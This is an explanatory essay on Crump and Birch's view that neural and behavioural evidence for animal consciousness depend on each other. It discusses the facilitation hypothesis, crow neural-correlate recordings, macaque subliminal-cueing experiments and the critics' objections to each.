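# Andrew Crump and Jonathan Birch on how neural and behavioural evidence for animal consciousness interact

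## The question and the theory-light approach

In 2022 the editors of a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* asked Andrew Crump and Jonathan Birch whether an animal's behaviour or its brain mechanisms are stronger evidence that it is conscious. In *Animal Consciousness*, Crump and Birch (2022) answered that neither is enough alone. They argued that brain recordings are hard to interpret without knowing which behaviours go with conscious experience, and that behavioural experiments can depend on the assumption that the animal's brain works like a human one. They proposed a coordinated programme in which neural and behavioural researchers test each other's assumptions.

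Crump, a biologist, and Birch, a philosopher, worked together at the London School of Economics on the Foundations of Animal Sentience project, which Birch led. Crump ran the part that put Birch's method into practice, starting with bumblebees, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Union's record of the project.

### Consciousness, pain and masking

The question is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Seeing a colour or being in pain feels like something, whereas dreamless sleep does not. Sentience is the capacity to feel, and in this literature it mostly refers to feelings such as pleasure and pain. Neither term means being awake or reacting to the surroundings. People who doubt that insects are conscious accept that insects do both.

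Nervous systems often respond to harm without any feeling. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex before feeling the pain. Nociception is the detection of the harmful stimulus, and pain is the experience that may come with it. *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?* points out that even comatose patients may draw back a leg when someone pinches the skin. Withdrawal alone is therefore poor evidence that an animal feels anything.

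Most researchers think that perception can also happen without experience. In a masking experiment, researchers show people a stimulus for a few hundredths of a second, with another image just before or after it. People report not seeing the stimulus, yet it can still influence what they do. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when people process it without consciously perceiving it, and supraliminal when they consciously perceive it. Experimenters can check that the mask worked by asking human subjects what they saw, but they can't ask a bee or an octopus, and most of the difficulties below come from that.

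### Too much theory, or too little

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) sorted methods by how much theory they assume. In a theory-heavy approach, researchers first work out what consciousness is in humans and then look for the same thing in animals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended this approach in the 1990s.

Birch's main example is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars, Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. On this theory, the human brain has a workspace that combines information from perception, emotion and memory and broadcasts the result to many other systems, including those for speech, planning and decisions. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, while processing that stays local remains unconscious. The evidence comes largely from masking and similar experiments on adults who can say what they saw.

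Birch argues that even if the theory is right about those adults, it would not settle whether a bee is conscious. On a cautious reading, the theory covers only healthy humans who can report their experiences. On a more ambitious reading, any global workspace makes its contents conscious, but researchers must then decide how much of the human network an animal can lack and still have a workspace. No other animal has the system for speech, and many may also lack the system for thinking about other minds. Requiring the full human set of systems would exclude every other animal, while accepting any sort of broadcasting would count very simple robots as conscious. Researchers could draw a line between these extremes only if they already knew which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious.

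Björn Merker's theory is less demanding. It places the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex that combines the senses and orients the body towards objects. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein applied the theory to insects in 2016, arguing that a structure called the central complex plays the same role in the insect brain. However, the human evidence for the theory is problematic. Merker relied on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex, and whose carers described them recognising people and responding to them with emotion. These children cannot report experiences, and they retain varying amounts of cortex. Blindsight also counts against the theory. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex but an intact midbrain say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, although their guesses about what is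 there are better than chance.

Birch calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence that having the full human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal can meet that condition. The evidence is much weaker for conditions that animals can meet, because it has to come from people who cannot say what they experience.

A theory-neutral approach tries to avoid all this by arguing directly from behaviour. In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), the philosopher Michael Tye borrowed Newton's rule that we should infer the same cause from the same effect. If an injury makes humans behave in a certain way because it hurts, and an animal with a similar injury behaves the same way, we may infer that it hurts the animal too. The inference fails only if we have a "defeater", a reason to think that something other than pain is causing the animal's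 behaviour.

Birch's counterexample is avoidance learning. Humans often learn to avoid things because they hurt. But a rat's spinal cord can also learn avoidance after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain, and so can the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Birch says it would be credulous to conclude from the learning alone that a disconnected spinal cord feels something, though he does not claim to know that it feels nothing. The doubt comes from anatomy, since the learning itself looks much like a whole animal's. Even here, then, the behavioural evidence depends on facts about the nervous system.

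Tye therefore needs a rule for what counts as a defeater. He denies that the lack of a cortex is one, citing the same hydranencephaly cases that Merker used. He has no comparable evidence for insects, whose brains differ from ours throughout. Any principled list of defeaters would amount to a theory of the minimum requirements for consciousness, and Birch thinks such a theory would be even harder to establish than global workspace theory.

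### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch's theory-light approach makes only a minimal assumption about consciousness, the facilitation hypothesis: when a subject perceives a stimulus with phenomenal consciousness, this "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" directed at the stimulus. The claim applies when everything else is equal, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. It rules out the views that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition and that its only effect is to let people report what they see. Birch argues that the hypothesis is compatible with every currently popular theory, whether the theory puts consciousness in the cortex or the midbrain.

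He proposes three abilities for the cluster, all on the basis of human experiments.

- **Trace conditioning** is learning to link two stimuli with a gap between them. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and then, about a second later, felt a puff of air at the eye. Those who were aware of the relation learned to blink in time for the puff. Distracted people who remained unaware of it did not, though they could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped, which is delay conditioning. Strictly, this shows the importance of noticing the relation, which is not quite the same as consciously hearing the tone.
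- **Rapid reversal learning** is adjusting quickly when a learned relation flips. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads, masked or unmasked, before a target appeared on one side of a screen. Both kinds of arrowhead nudged responses in the direction they pointed. Only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned where the target would actually appear and adapted when the experimenters reversed the rule. The blocks had 100 trials each, so slower unconscious learning remains possible.
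- **Cross-modal learning** links one sense with another, such as a smell with a sound. The evidence here is the least settled. One experiment found that lip movements stop altering the speech sounds that people hear once people no longer consciously see the lips. Another reported that people can link sounds and images while perceiving both unconsciously, though Birch doubts that it excluded everyone who had consciously heard a sound.

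If conscious perception contributes to each of these abilities, they should cluster, because whatever removes conscious perception of a stimulus should weaken them all together. Birch expects this correlation within a single experiment, over an individual's development and ageing, and between species as abilities evolve. He compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease. No set of symptoms guarantees the disease, but several that regularly occur together are much better evidence than one.

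Even if bees showed all three abilities, a sceptic could still say that they exercise them unconsciously. So the next step is to repeat the human comparison in the animal. Experimenters would mask the stimuli, or distract the animal, and check whether trace conditioning disappears while delay conditioning survives. They would then try the same procedure on reversal learning and cross-modal learning. Bees cannot report whether the mask worked, but Birch thinks that the pattern of results could show whether it did. If one procedure switches off every ability in the cluster and spares the simpler ones, that supports both the claim that the mask blocked conscious perception and the claim that the abilities in the cluster depend on conscious perception. The reasoning is somewhat circular, but the results would still be informative because they could easily come out mixed.

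By 2020, experiments had shown that bees have some of the abilities in the cluster. They learn reversals in well under 100 trials, and bumblebees that had learned to prefer a circular pattern of scent then preferred circular patterns by sight. Honeybees can link an odour to sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but nobody had shown that they learn the length of the gap, which is the part of trace conditioning that Clark and Squire tied to awareness. Nobody had tested any of these abilities under masking. Birch did not take a side in the debate about insects.

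Birch's 2020 paper gives neural evidence a small role. He expected neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that is the basis of conscious experience, to vary a great deal between groups of animals, and he suspected that the best available case for consciousness in creatures with very different nervous systems would rest on cognition. His 2022 paper with Crump gives neural evidence a much larger role.

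Birch has also used "theory-light" in a looser sense. He and Crump wrote eight criteria for sentience with three colleagues, and Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) also called that work theory-light in *Animal sentience research*, a reply to commentators. They meant that people with many different theories could accept that the indicators raise the probability of sentience, as long as they agree that pain has a role in centralised, flexible responses to injury that go beyond reflexes. This assumption concerns pain, whereas the facilitation hypothesis concerns perception in general, and applying it does not require separating conscious from unconscious processing in the animal. One commentator suggested looking for that separation. Crump, Browning and colleagues agreed that the results would be compelling but left this to future research, because the criteria were meant to sum up existing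 evidence for people who write animal welfare law.

### Objections

The facilitation hypothesis compares conscious with unconscious perception, so it depends on there being unconscious perception. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight patients have degraded conscious vision, which they fail to report because they are cautious about what they count as seeing. The visual system would still process some information unconsciously, such as edges, but nobody would unconsciously see an object. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, notes that a general view of this kind would make Birch's comparative claim trivially false, though he does not pursue the point.

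Birch takes unconscious perception for granted in his 2020 paper, and neither that paper nor the one with Crump answers Phillips on this point, though others have. The philosopher David Rosenthal, whose paper *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* is otherwise critical of Birch, regards masking studies as conclusive evidence of unconscious perception. Matthias Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that the main attack on unconscious perception confuses being conscious of something with being conscious of the features that the task depends on. If Phillips is right, masking may only turn clear experience into faint experience. The masking test would then compare two grades of consciousness in an animal without showing that the animal is conscious at all.

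Rosenthal himself finds the facilitation hypothesis "highly questionable" for another reason. Unconscious perception usually involves a weaker signal in the brain, and that weakness alone might explain why people do less with what they perceive unconsciously. In *Consciousness doesn't do that*, Michel (2026) applies this explanation to trace conditioning. He argues that distraction weakens the signal from the tone, and that trace conditioning suffers first because it is harder than delay conditioning. He adds that trace conditioning occurs in quiet sleep and even under anaesthesia. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) disputes the claim about signal strength but finds Michel's wider challenge to markers like trace conditioning convincing. Crump and Birch address the signal problem in their discussion of macaques.

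Trace conditioning now looks like a doubtful member of the cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Animal Consciousness*, which Birch co-wrote and revised in January 2026, holds that the list of abilities should change as the human evidence changes, and that only the general idea of facilitation stays fixed. That seems reasonable for a young science, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because researchers can always replace a failed marker with another.

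Gottlieb's own objection is that a hypothesis can be compatible with every theory while its markers are compatible with only a few. He treats trace conditioning as a sign that information has entered something like a global workspace. Global workspace theorists will count that as evidence of consciousness, but most higher-order theorists will not, because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature is aware of being in it. Fruit flies can do trace conditioning with gaps of up to 20 seconds between stimuli, but on most higher-order theories they are still very unlikely to be conscious.

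How damaging this is depends on what "evidence" means. Gottlieb requires the marker to make consciousness more likely than not and to have an explanatory link to it. He grants that many theories could accept the weaker claim that the marker raises the probability of consciousness, which is all Crump and colleagues claim for their criteria. Birch's 2020 paper is more vulnerable, because in it he hopes to infer consciousness as the best explanation of the whole cluster.

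Rosenthal also defends Dennett's rule that theory must come first. He argues that behaviour reveals what a mental state represents but not whether the state is conscious, so only an account of how conscious states differ from unconscious ones could show which markers to trust. He rejects the objection that theorists disagree, since disagreement does not show that any particular theory is wrong. People still needed a theory of motion before modern physics provided an acceptable one.

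Birch had already argued in 2020 that committing to a theory now would mean doing so before evidence from across the animal kingdom has been gathered, and that theory-light work could supply that evidence. For instance, if every animal with the cluster turned out to have some core broadcasting mechanism, that would support an ambitious version of global workspace theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers gold as a precedent. Early investigators identified it by its shine and malleability long before anyone knew its atomic structure, and some of their samples turned out not to be gold. The entry acknowledges that consciousness is a harder case because, verbal report aside, researchers do not agree even on the first markers.

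Birch seems to have the stronger argument here. Rosenthal takes the case against theory-first work to rest mainly on the lack of consensus. But the dilemma of demandingness would remain even if everyone agreed on a single theory of human consciousness, because the theory might still not settle which human features an animal can lack and still be conscious. Rosenthal replies that we know what consciousness is only from the human case. Birch can accept this, since his own markers come from experiments on humans.

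## Why the crow brain recordings depend on behaviour

Brain research on consciousness also started with people who can say what they experience. Much of it is a search for neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). Researchers compare brain activity in conscious and unconscious conditions, such as when people are awake or anaesthetised, or when they see or miss a faint image. Activity that regularly accompanies the conscious condition is a candidate NCC.

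Crump and Birch point out that "correlate" is a misleading word for what these researchers want to find, which is the brain activity that is the basis of an experience. The causes and effects of an experience may correlate with it just as well. For example, if an experimenter controls what you see, the experimenter's brain activity will correlate with your experience, even though it is only a remote cause of that experience.

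### The problem with reports

Experimenters usually sort trials into seen and unseen by having people say "I saw it" or press a button. The two sets of trials then differ in the report as well as in the experience, so the extra brain activity could reflect either. This is one reason neuroscientists still disagree about where consciousness arises in the human brain. Supporters of global workspace theory point to a network of frontal and parietal regions. Their opponents attribute that activity to introspection and reporting, and favour a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex.

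Confounds can be NCC precursors, such as attention to the stimulus, which come before the experience and may help cause it. They can also be NCC consequences, such as reporting, introspection and some uses of working memory, which follow the experience and draw on it.

No-report methods try to remove the most obvious consequence of an experience, which is reporting it. Frässle and colleagues showed people a different image in each eye, which makes them see the two images alternate. Eye movements and pupil size change with each switch. The researchers checked these signs against people's reports, and could then follow the switches without asking. Frontal activity differed when people did not have to report, so the researchers linked it to reporting rather than to the experience. Other teams have used eye movements in a similar way with cats and macaques.

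These methods do not exclude precursors. Crump and Birch compare the eye signals to a barometer, which falls faster before a more violent storm but is not part of the storm. Pupil size may reflect what the visual areas represent before any of it becomes conscious. If so, brain activity that matches pupil size is only a precursor. The methods also need reports at the start to show that the eye signals track experience at all, and researchers cannot get reports from an animal unless some of its behaviour counts as one.

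### Blindsight in monkeys

The same gap had already appeared in work on macaques. In 1995 Cowey and Stoerig tested monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, which causes blindsight in humans. In one task the monkeys had to indicate where a stimulus was, and in the other, a yes-no task, they had to indicate whether there was a stimulus at all. Much like human patients, they could locate stimuli that they treated as absent in the yes-no task. Yoshida and Isa found a similar pattern in 2015 with more rigorous methods.

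Critics such as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argue that a monkey's "no" response may be another trained behaviour controlled by unconscious information, rather than a report that it sees nothing. Heyes assumes, on non-scientific grounds, that many animals are conscious, but she objects to the quality of the evidence. Crump and Birch conclude that the experiment bears more directly on which brain regions are involved in monkeys' conscious vision than on whether they have it. If we assume that monkeys see consciously, the experiment helps to show whether their conscious vision depends on the same brain regions as ours.

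### Two crows and a grey square

Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert, of the University of Tübingen, extended the search for NCCs to birds in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). Birds have no layered cerebral cortex, and their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago. If crows have conscious perception, consciousness does not need a cortex like ours.

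The team trained two carrion crows to hold their heads still in front of a screen. On half the trials a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds, and on the other half the screen stayed black. After a 2.5-second delay, a red or blue square signalled how the crow should respond.

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Crow saw the grey square** | Move the head | Keep still |
| **Crow did not see it** | Keep still | Move the head |

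The grey square varied in brightness, and the crows answered almost perfectly when it was bright. The team made the faintest squares dim enough that each bird gave the "seen" answer only about half the time. These trials matter most because the bird's answer changes while the stimulus stays the same.

While the crows worked, the team recorded from 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a brain region with a role like that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. One population of neurons tracked the brightness of the square, and responded the same way to equally faint squares whatever the crow went on to answer. A second population tracked the answer, firing differently before "seen" and "not seen" responses to identical squares. Activity mainly reflected brightness at first and the answer later. Nieder's team proposed the second population as an NCC.

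Because the colour cue came only after the delay, the crow could not know during the delay whether it would have to move. If "seen" had always meant a nod, the second population might only have been preparing the nod.

Wagener and Nieder (2024) reanalysed the recordings in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, giving a better idea of the size of the effect. Of the 480 neurons, 262 distinguished clearly visible squares from blank screens at some point in the trial. Only 21 also tracked the crow's answer to faint squares while the square was on the screen, and 47 did so during the delay. Given one "seen" and one "not seen" trial with a faint square, someone could tell them apart from the firing of a typical delay neuron about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same neurons' firing leaned towards "seen" when the crow wrongly reported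 a square on a blank screen, though more weakly (about 55%). These false alarms suggest that the signal follows the bird's judgement rather than what was on the screen.

The 2020 paper called the activity "an empirical marker of avian consciousness" and took it to refute the view that only animals with a layered cortex have sensory consciousness. Nieder said in the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020) that conscious experience can arise "independently of the cerebral cortex". The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün explained the reasoning in a commentary, *The conscious crow* (2021), arguing that because scientists accept similar patterns in humans and other primates as correlates of visual consciousness, they should accept them in crows too.

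### Is the head movement a report?

A weak point in the parity argument is that researchers can use people's own accounts to link the neural pattern to experience in humans, but in the crow experiment they have to rely on a head movement. Whether a head movement can establish that link is the question at issue.

A critic can agree that the second population does something between sensing and acting. Crump and Birch list attention, working memory, planning and several other processes that might be separable from conscious perception. The neurons might register that the square was unexpected, or that it calls for a change from the bird's default response. The late cue stops the crow from preparing a particular movement, but it does not exclude any of these possibilities. A crow could still settle on "move if the cue is red" as soon as the square appears. Wagener and Nieder therefore go too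 far when they write that the design "precluded report-related processes".

The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund thinks that the neurons track a perceptual decision. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), he argues that an animal making such a decision can choose either way on the same sensory input, so the activity of some neurons must differ between the two choices whether or not the animal feels anything. He adds that researchers have found similar activity in other species without calling it a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), and that Nieder's team admitted in their discussion that it was unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness, as opposed to information that they can use and report. That large concession is hard to reconcile with the team's headline claim.

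Recent work from Nieder's unit fits Gutfreund's reading. In *Neurons in the Crow NCL Accumulate Evidence During Rapid Decision-Making*, Schmidbauer and a co-author (2026) recorded from the same brain region while crows judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The neurons' firing predicted the birds' choices even when the dots moved at random, and it rose with the strength of the evidence. In the abstract, they describe this activity as decision-making and do not mention consciousness. The crows answered very quickly, so some of the activity may be related to their response movements, a possibility the 2020 design excluded. Still, the study shows that decision signals are common in this region.

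The delay in the 2020 task is the best reason to doubt that a crow could do it without consciously seeing the square. Clark and Squire's trace conditioning experiments suggested that people need awareness to link events across a gap, although Michel disputes this. But Van Gaal and colleagues found that a masked stop signal can hold back a person's movement, and an unseen square might keep a crow still in the same way. Crump and Birch acknowledge that the human task was simpler, so this finding shows only that the unconscious explanation is possible.

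The crows' training makes it more plausible that they were giving a trained response to an unconscious prime. Nieder told Crump and Birch that one bird had 26,000 training trials and the other 41,000. In a review of masking experiments, Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer concluded that unseen stimuli can trigger only a limited range of prepared responses, while conscious perception lets people form new plans. Tens of thousands of trials could easily produce such prepared responses. The crows weren't necessarily responding out of habit, since a bird may need long practice to learn a rule that a person could follow after one sentence of instruction. But the experiment cannot distinguish a report of experience from a trained response to an unconscious prime.

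One result in the reanalysis also points to learning. Of the 47 delay neurons, 28 fired more when the crow went on to answer "not seen". Wagener and Nieder interpret this as active coding of the experience of absence. They also suggest that "nothing" became a category because the crows earned rewards for responding to it, and that neurons probably came to represent it through trial and error. If the neurons had only learned the two answers in the task, they would fire in much the same way.

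In a later paper, *In search for consciousness in animals*, Nieder (2022) accepts that many delayed responses need no consciousness, because the animal can choose its response as soon as the stimulus appears. But if the response also depends on a rule given after the delay, the animal has to keep the stimulus in working memory, which he regards as a conscious form of memory. Nieder therefore treats working memory as a sign of consciousness, while Crump and Birch treat it as a possible confound. The weak step in his argument is the link between working memory and consciousness. Nieder cites researchers who dispute it, and Gutfreund cites work on unconscious working memory.

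Nieder also gives behavioural indicators "a privileged role" in his 2022 paper, so his view is close to Crump and Birch's. But he is more sceptical than Birch about combining many indicators. He doubts that having a whole set of abilities makes an animal conscious if each ability can occur without consciousness. That would be a good objection to a theory of what produces consciousness, but Birch uses his cluster of indicators only as evidence, as a doctor uses symptoms.

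### What a better report would look like

Crump and Birch want animals to report in ways that are hard to explain by unconscious processing. The crow's rule already required the bird to integrate information over time, and it could also require the bird to combine features. Human unconscious vision can process colour and shape separately but is poor at combining them, so a rule that applied only to grey squares, and not to grey circles or white squares, would be a harder test.

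Integration across the senses would be better still. Crump and Birch's model is a 2020 experiment by Solvi, Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, who rewarded bumblebees for approaching either a sphere or a cube that they could see but not touch. In the dark, where they had to rely on touch, the bees then spent more time on the rewarded shape. A crow might similarly learn to report an object by sight and then have to report it through another sense. The experiment is a useful model because the bees applied what they had learned in a sense that the training had not used, though they were not reporting whether they perceived anything.

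Response speed might also help distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Unconscious responses can be faster because they draw on a small set of prepared options. If an animal had a fast system that gave a few fixed responses and a slower one that gave varied and flexible ones, the fast system might be unconscious and the slower one conscious.

Corvids can behave in flexible and novel ways, but this behaviour does not track a stimulus from trial to trial as a report does. Neural recording also needs many repetitions. Nieder's crows completed 22,447 and 18,548 trials during the recording sessions alone, and no response stays novel for that long. Researchers could perhaps test a new kind of report on its first few trials, before the bird has practised it, and start recording only if the bird passes.

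### Do the recordings add anything?

If crows pass these tests, the case for their consciousness would rest on their behaviour, together with the facilitation hypothesis extended to birds. Crump and Birch say that finding the brain region responsible would "neither weaken nor strengthen this case". It might reveal the neural basis of consciousness in crows, although researchers would still have to separate that basis from its precursors and consequences. They conclude that there is no "neural shortcut" to evidence of conscious perception in animals. The claim about the cortex also depends on behaviour, because we would have to know that the crows consciously saw the square before the recordings could show that consciousness does not require a cortex.

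The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who answered the same question in the same journal issue, gives neural evidence more weight. In a short statement in Birch, Broom and colleagues (2022), *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*, he argues from human blindsight that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an animal is conscious. His main example is again the monkey. Conscious vision in humans needs an intact pathway from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe, while blindsight uses a route that bypasses it. Monkeys have both pathways, and damage to the first affects their behaviour in the same way as in humans. Lamme thinks that anyone who denies that the monkey has lost conscious sensation must believe that humans alone have something beyond the brain.

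His full article, *Behavioural and Neural Evidence for Conscious Sensation in Animals* (2022), extends the argument to sleep, anaesthesia, masking and rivalry. He says consciousness appears to us as a contrast, and "you cannot lose what you didn't have to begin with". If an animal's brain and behaviour both show a similar contrast, the two states should differ in what they are like for it. He finds the evidence unequivocal in monkeys and possibly in insects.

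Lamme's argument is persuasive for monkeys, whose visual pathways closely match ours. It is much weaker for crows, and Lamme lists birds among the animals for which the situation is less clear, mostly for lack of evidence. A sceptic could also say that the contrast in a very different brain is between two kinds of unconscious processing, so that whatever the animal loses in moving from one to the other, it is not experience.

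Crump and Birch seem right that neural recordings can't replace behavioural evidence, but their claim that the recordings would make no difference to the case is too strong. Later in the paper, they accept that discovering a profoundly different neural mechanism could undermine a good behavioural case. If that discovery would make consciousness less likely, looking for such a difference and not finding it must make consciousness at least slightly more likely. Neural evidence could therefore add support once the behaviour is convincing. The amount of support would depend on how closely the activity resembled whatever is distinctive of conscious processing in humans.

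The crow recordings don't yet go far in that direction. Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, suggests the shift from brightness to answer resembles "ignition", the sudden and lasting activation that marks entry into the global workspace. He says testing for the workspace's broadcast would require recording from many sites at once. Gianmarco Maldarelli and Güntürkün take a favourable view of the bird evidence in *Conscious birds* (2025). But *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to the theme issue that contains their paper, reports that the bird data so far seem consistent with all three neural theories they consider and do not discriminate between them.

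## Why the macaque results depend on assumptions about the brain

In Crump and Birch's second example, the researchers measured only behaviour but had to make an assumption about brains, whereas the crow team recorded neurons and had to assume that a head movement reported an experience. In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks in which people behave in opposite ways depending on whether they consciously see a stimulus, then gave similar tasks to monkeys. Their seven experiments involved 145 adult humans and four rhesus macaques.

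### A cue on the wrong side

In the main task, a person or monkey looks at the centre of a screen and then has to find a target that appears on the left or right. Just before the target appears, a star flashes on the opposite side, so anyone who learns to look away from the star will find the target sooner. The star lasts either 250 milliseconds (ms), long enough for most people to see it, or only 17 or 33 ms, when people report not seeing it. For comparison, some trials use stars that don't predict where the target will appear.

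A sudden flash attracts attention automatically. In *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues*, Prasad and Mishra (2019) review experiments in which flashes affect people's responses without being consciously seen. If a target follows in the same place within about a tenth of a second, people usually respond faster. A subliminal star on the side opposite the target should therefore slow them down, because they have to shift their attention back across the screen. A visible star attracts attention too, but people can learn that it predicts a target on the other side and look there instead.

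The results matched these predictions in both species. Humans and macaques found the target faster after a 250 ms star than after uninformative stars. They were slightly slower after a subliminal star than after uninformative subliminal stars.

In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) describe a second task, a guessing game with two treasure chests. The star marked one chest and the reward was always in the other. The 36 people who played easily learned the rule when they could see the star, but scored below the 50% expected from guessing when it was subliminal. The monkeys also learned with visible stars, but with subliminal ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. Chance alone would produce such a low score about twice in 10,000 attempts.

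The monkeys' below-chance score is more informative than a score at chance would have been, because monkeys that had missed the star altogether would have been right about half the time. The brief star must therefore have influenced their choices.

Prasad and Mishra note that a flash first draws attention to its location, but after a longer delay people respond more slowly there. In the main task, a 250 ms star might therefore give the opposite side a small advantage even if nobody had learned the rule. This effect would not explain why the monkeys improved with practice in the chest task.

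### Double dissociation

Psychologists had already used the same logic with words. In one task, people see the word SPICE and then have to complete "SPI…" with a different word. They tend to write something like SPIKE if they consciously saw SPICE, but tend to write SPICE if it was subliminal. Ben-Haim and colleagues call this pattern a crossover double dissociation, because the subliminal stimulus changes behaviour in the opposite direction from the visible one, rather than just having a weaker effect.

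The psychologist Robert Hampton (2021) objects to the term "double dissociation" in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* He says it requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two behavioural outcomes. In memory research, for example, damage to the temporal lobes impairs kinds of memory that people experience consciously, while damage to the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, impairs kinds that are often unconscious. Scientists often treat such a pattern as the strongest evidence for two independent systems. The macaque team varied only the duration of the cue and, by Hampton's count, used only one task. Crump and Birch keep the term but acknowledge that some define it more narrowly.

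Hampton's objection affects how the results can be explained, as well as the terminology. If only the cue's duration varies, a sceptic can explain both results by signal strength. A weak signal might be enough to attract attention, while learning a rule takes a stronger one. Performance would then get worse and later better as the cue lasted longer, even if the monkey never switched from unconscious to conscious perception.

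### Two controls that only humans can take

A visible stimulus may work better because it is stronger, not because it is consciously perceived. The macaque team addressed this signal strength confound with two further experiments on people.

In one experiment, the researchers told some participants about the subliminal cues partway through. Many then reported seeing the cues, and they performed nearly as well as people who had the 250 ms version. The cues had not changed, so Crump and Birch take the result to suggest that awareness caused the improvement.

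In the other, participants knew from the start that the target would appear opposite the cue, so they had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse than chance when they did not. Easier learning therefore can't be the only reason visible cues help.

Neither control measures the strength of the signal inside the brain, which is Rosenthal and Michel's concern. People who know about a faint cue probably pay more attention to it, which could strengthen the brain's response to the same flash. Still, the controls make a simple explanation based on the stimulus much less plausible for humans.

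Nobody can tell a macaque about the cues or ask whether it saw them. Crump and Birch point out that the team relied, without saying so, on an argument from analogy. Humans and macaques behave alike in the task, and signal strength does not explain the human results, so it probably does not explain the macaque results either. Crump and Birch find this persuasive, but only because human and macaque brains are so similar. That similarity already makes it extremely plausible that macaques are conscious, so the argument is most persuasive for animals that people already have good reason to think are conscious.

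Ben-Haim and colleagues hoped that researchers could use their method "across the animal kingdom", but the analogy with humans is too weak for bees, crabs and octopuses. These animals' brains differ so much from ours that signal strength could explain their behaviour even if it does not explain human behaviour.

Crump and Birch cite two rat studies as evidence that masks do not reliably produce human-like responses even in other mammals. In *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats*, Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2018) reported that masks did not affect the performance of well-trained rats, although masks did alter activity in the visual cortex of anaesthetised ones. In *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*, Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2019) tried a simpler detection task. Masking reduced detection on average, but the effect was statistically significant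 in only three of seven rats. Dell and colleagues suspect that the task was close to the limit of what rats can do. If so, the main obstacle in rats may be the training rather than a difference in how they see.

### The agnostic reading

Hampton accepts the macaque data and calls the experiments clever and well conducted, but he disagrees about what they add. He distinguishes "inclusivists", who infer consciousness when an animal behaves like a conscious human, from "agnostics", who want independent evidence that the animal is aware. He thinks someone who is unsure whether a dog suffers should still act as if it does, but that science needs stricter standards than ethics does.

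To an agnostic, the cueing task is one more parallel between humans and monkeys. The blindsight experiments had already provided a similar one, and researchers had also found that monkeys with undamaged brains can sometimes locate things they fail to detect. Hampton argues that more such parallels won't settle the matter without a theory of what consciousness does. People learn grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously, he writes, "yet we need consciousness simply to look away from a star!" The theory would have to explain why the visual system responds to a 17 ms star but can learn to look away only from a longer one.

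He suggests one possible answer, that only conscious thought can inhibit an automatic response. Van Gaal's finding that masked stop signals can inhibit a movement counts against a simple version of that idea. The facilitation hypothesis is more modest, but it does not explain how conscious perception helps.

Gutfreund is more pessimistic. He suggests that a long cue is noticeable enough to enter working memory, where it can help the monkey override a reflex, with or without awareness. He calls the argument from human reports circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a human also feels like one, but that charge seems too strong. The reports show that the task separates seen from unseen cues in humans, and the team then extrapolates to monkeys. The strength of that extrapolation depends largely on how alike the two species are, which is Crump and Birch's point.

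### The same threshold in different tasks

In their 2021 commentary *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, Crump and Birch proposed a way to deal with signal strength without relying on similar brains. They developed it in the 2022 paper under the name "systematic facilitation".

Experimenters would vary the duration or contrast of a stimulus continuously, rather than comparing a few durations, and look for a sudden change in performance. That change would mark a possible subjective threshold, where unconscious perception gives way to conscious perception. They would then check whether the same threshold appears in other tasks. Birch had suggested in 2020 that masking might switch off a cluster of abilities together. The new prediction is more specific, that the abilities should all change at about the same duration.

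Crump and Birch imagine a threshold of about 50 ms. If it existed in bees, experiments with flashes just below and just above it might turn out like this:

| Task | 40 ms flash | 60 ms flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Spatial cueing** (reward opposite the flash) | Bee finds the reward more slowly | Bee finds the reward faster |
| **Trace conditioning** (sugar after a gap) | Bee does not learn the link | Bee learns the link |
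| **Reversal learning** (the rule flips) | Bee adjusts slowly or not at all | Bee adjusts quickly |

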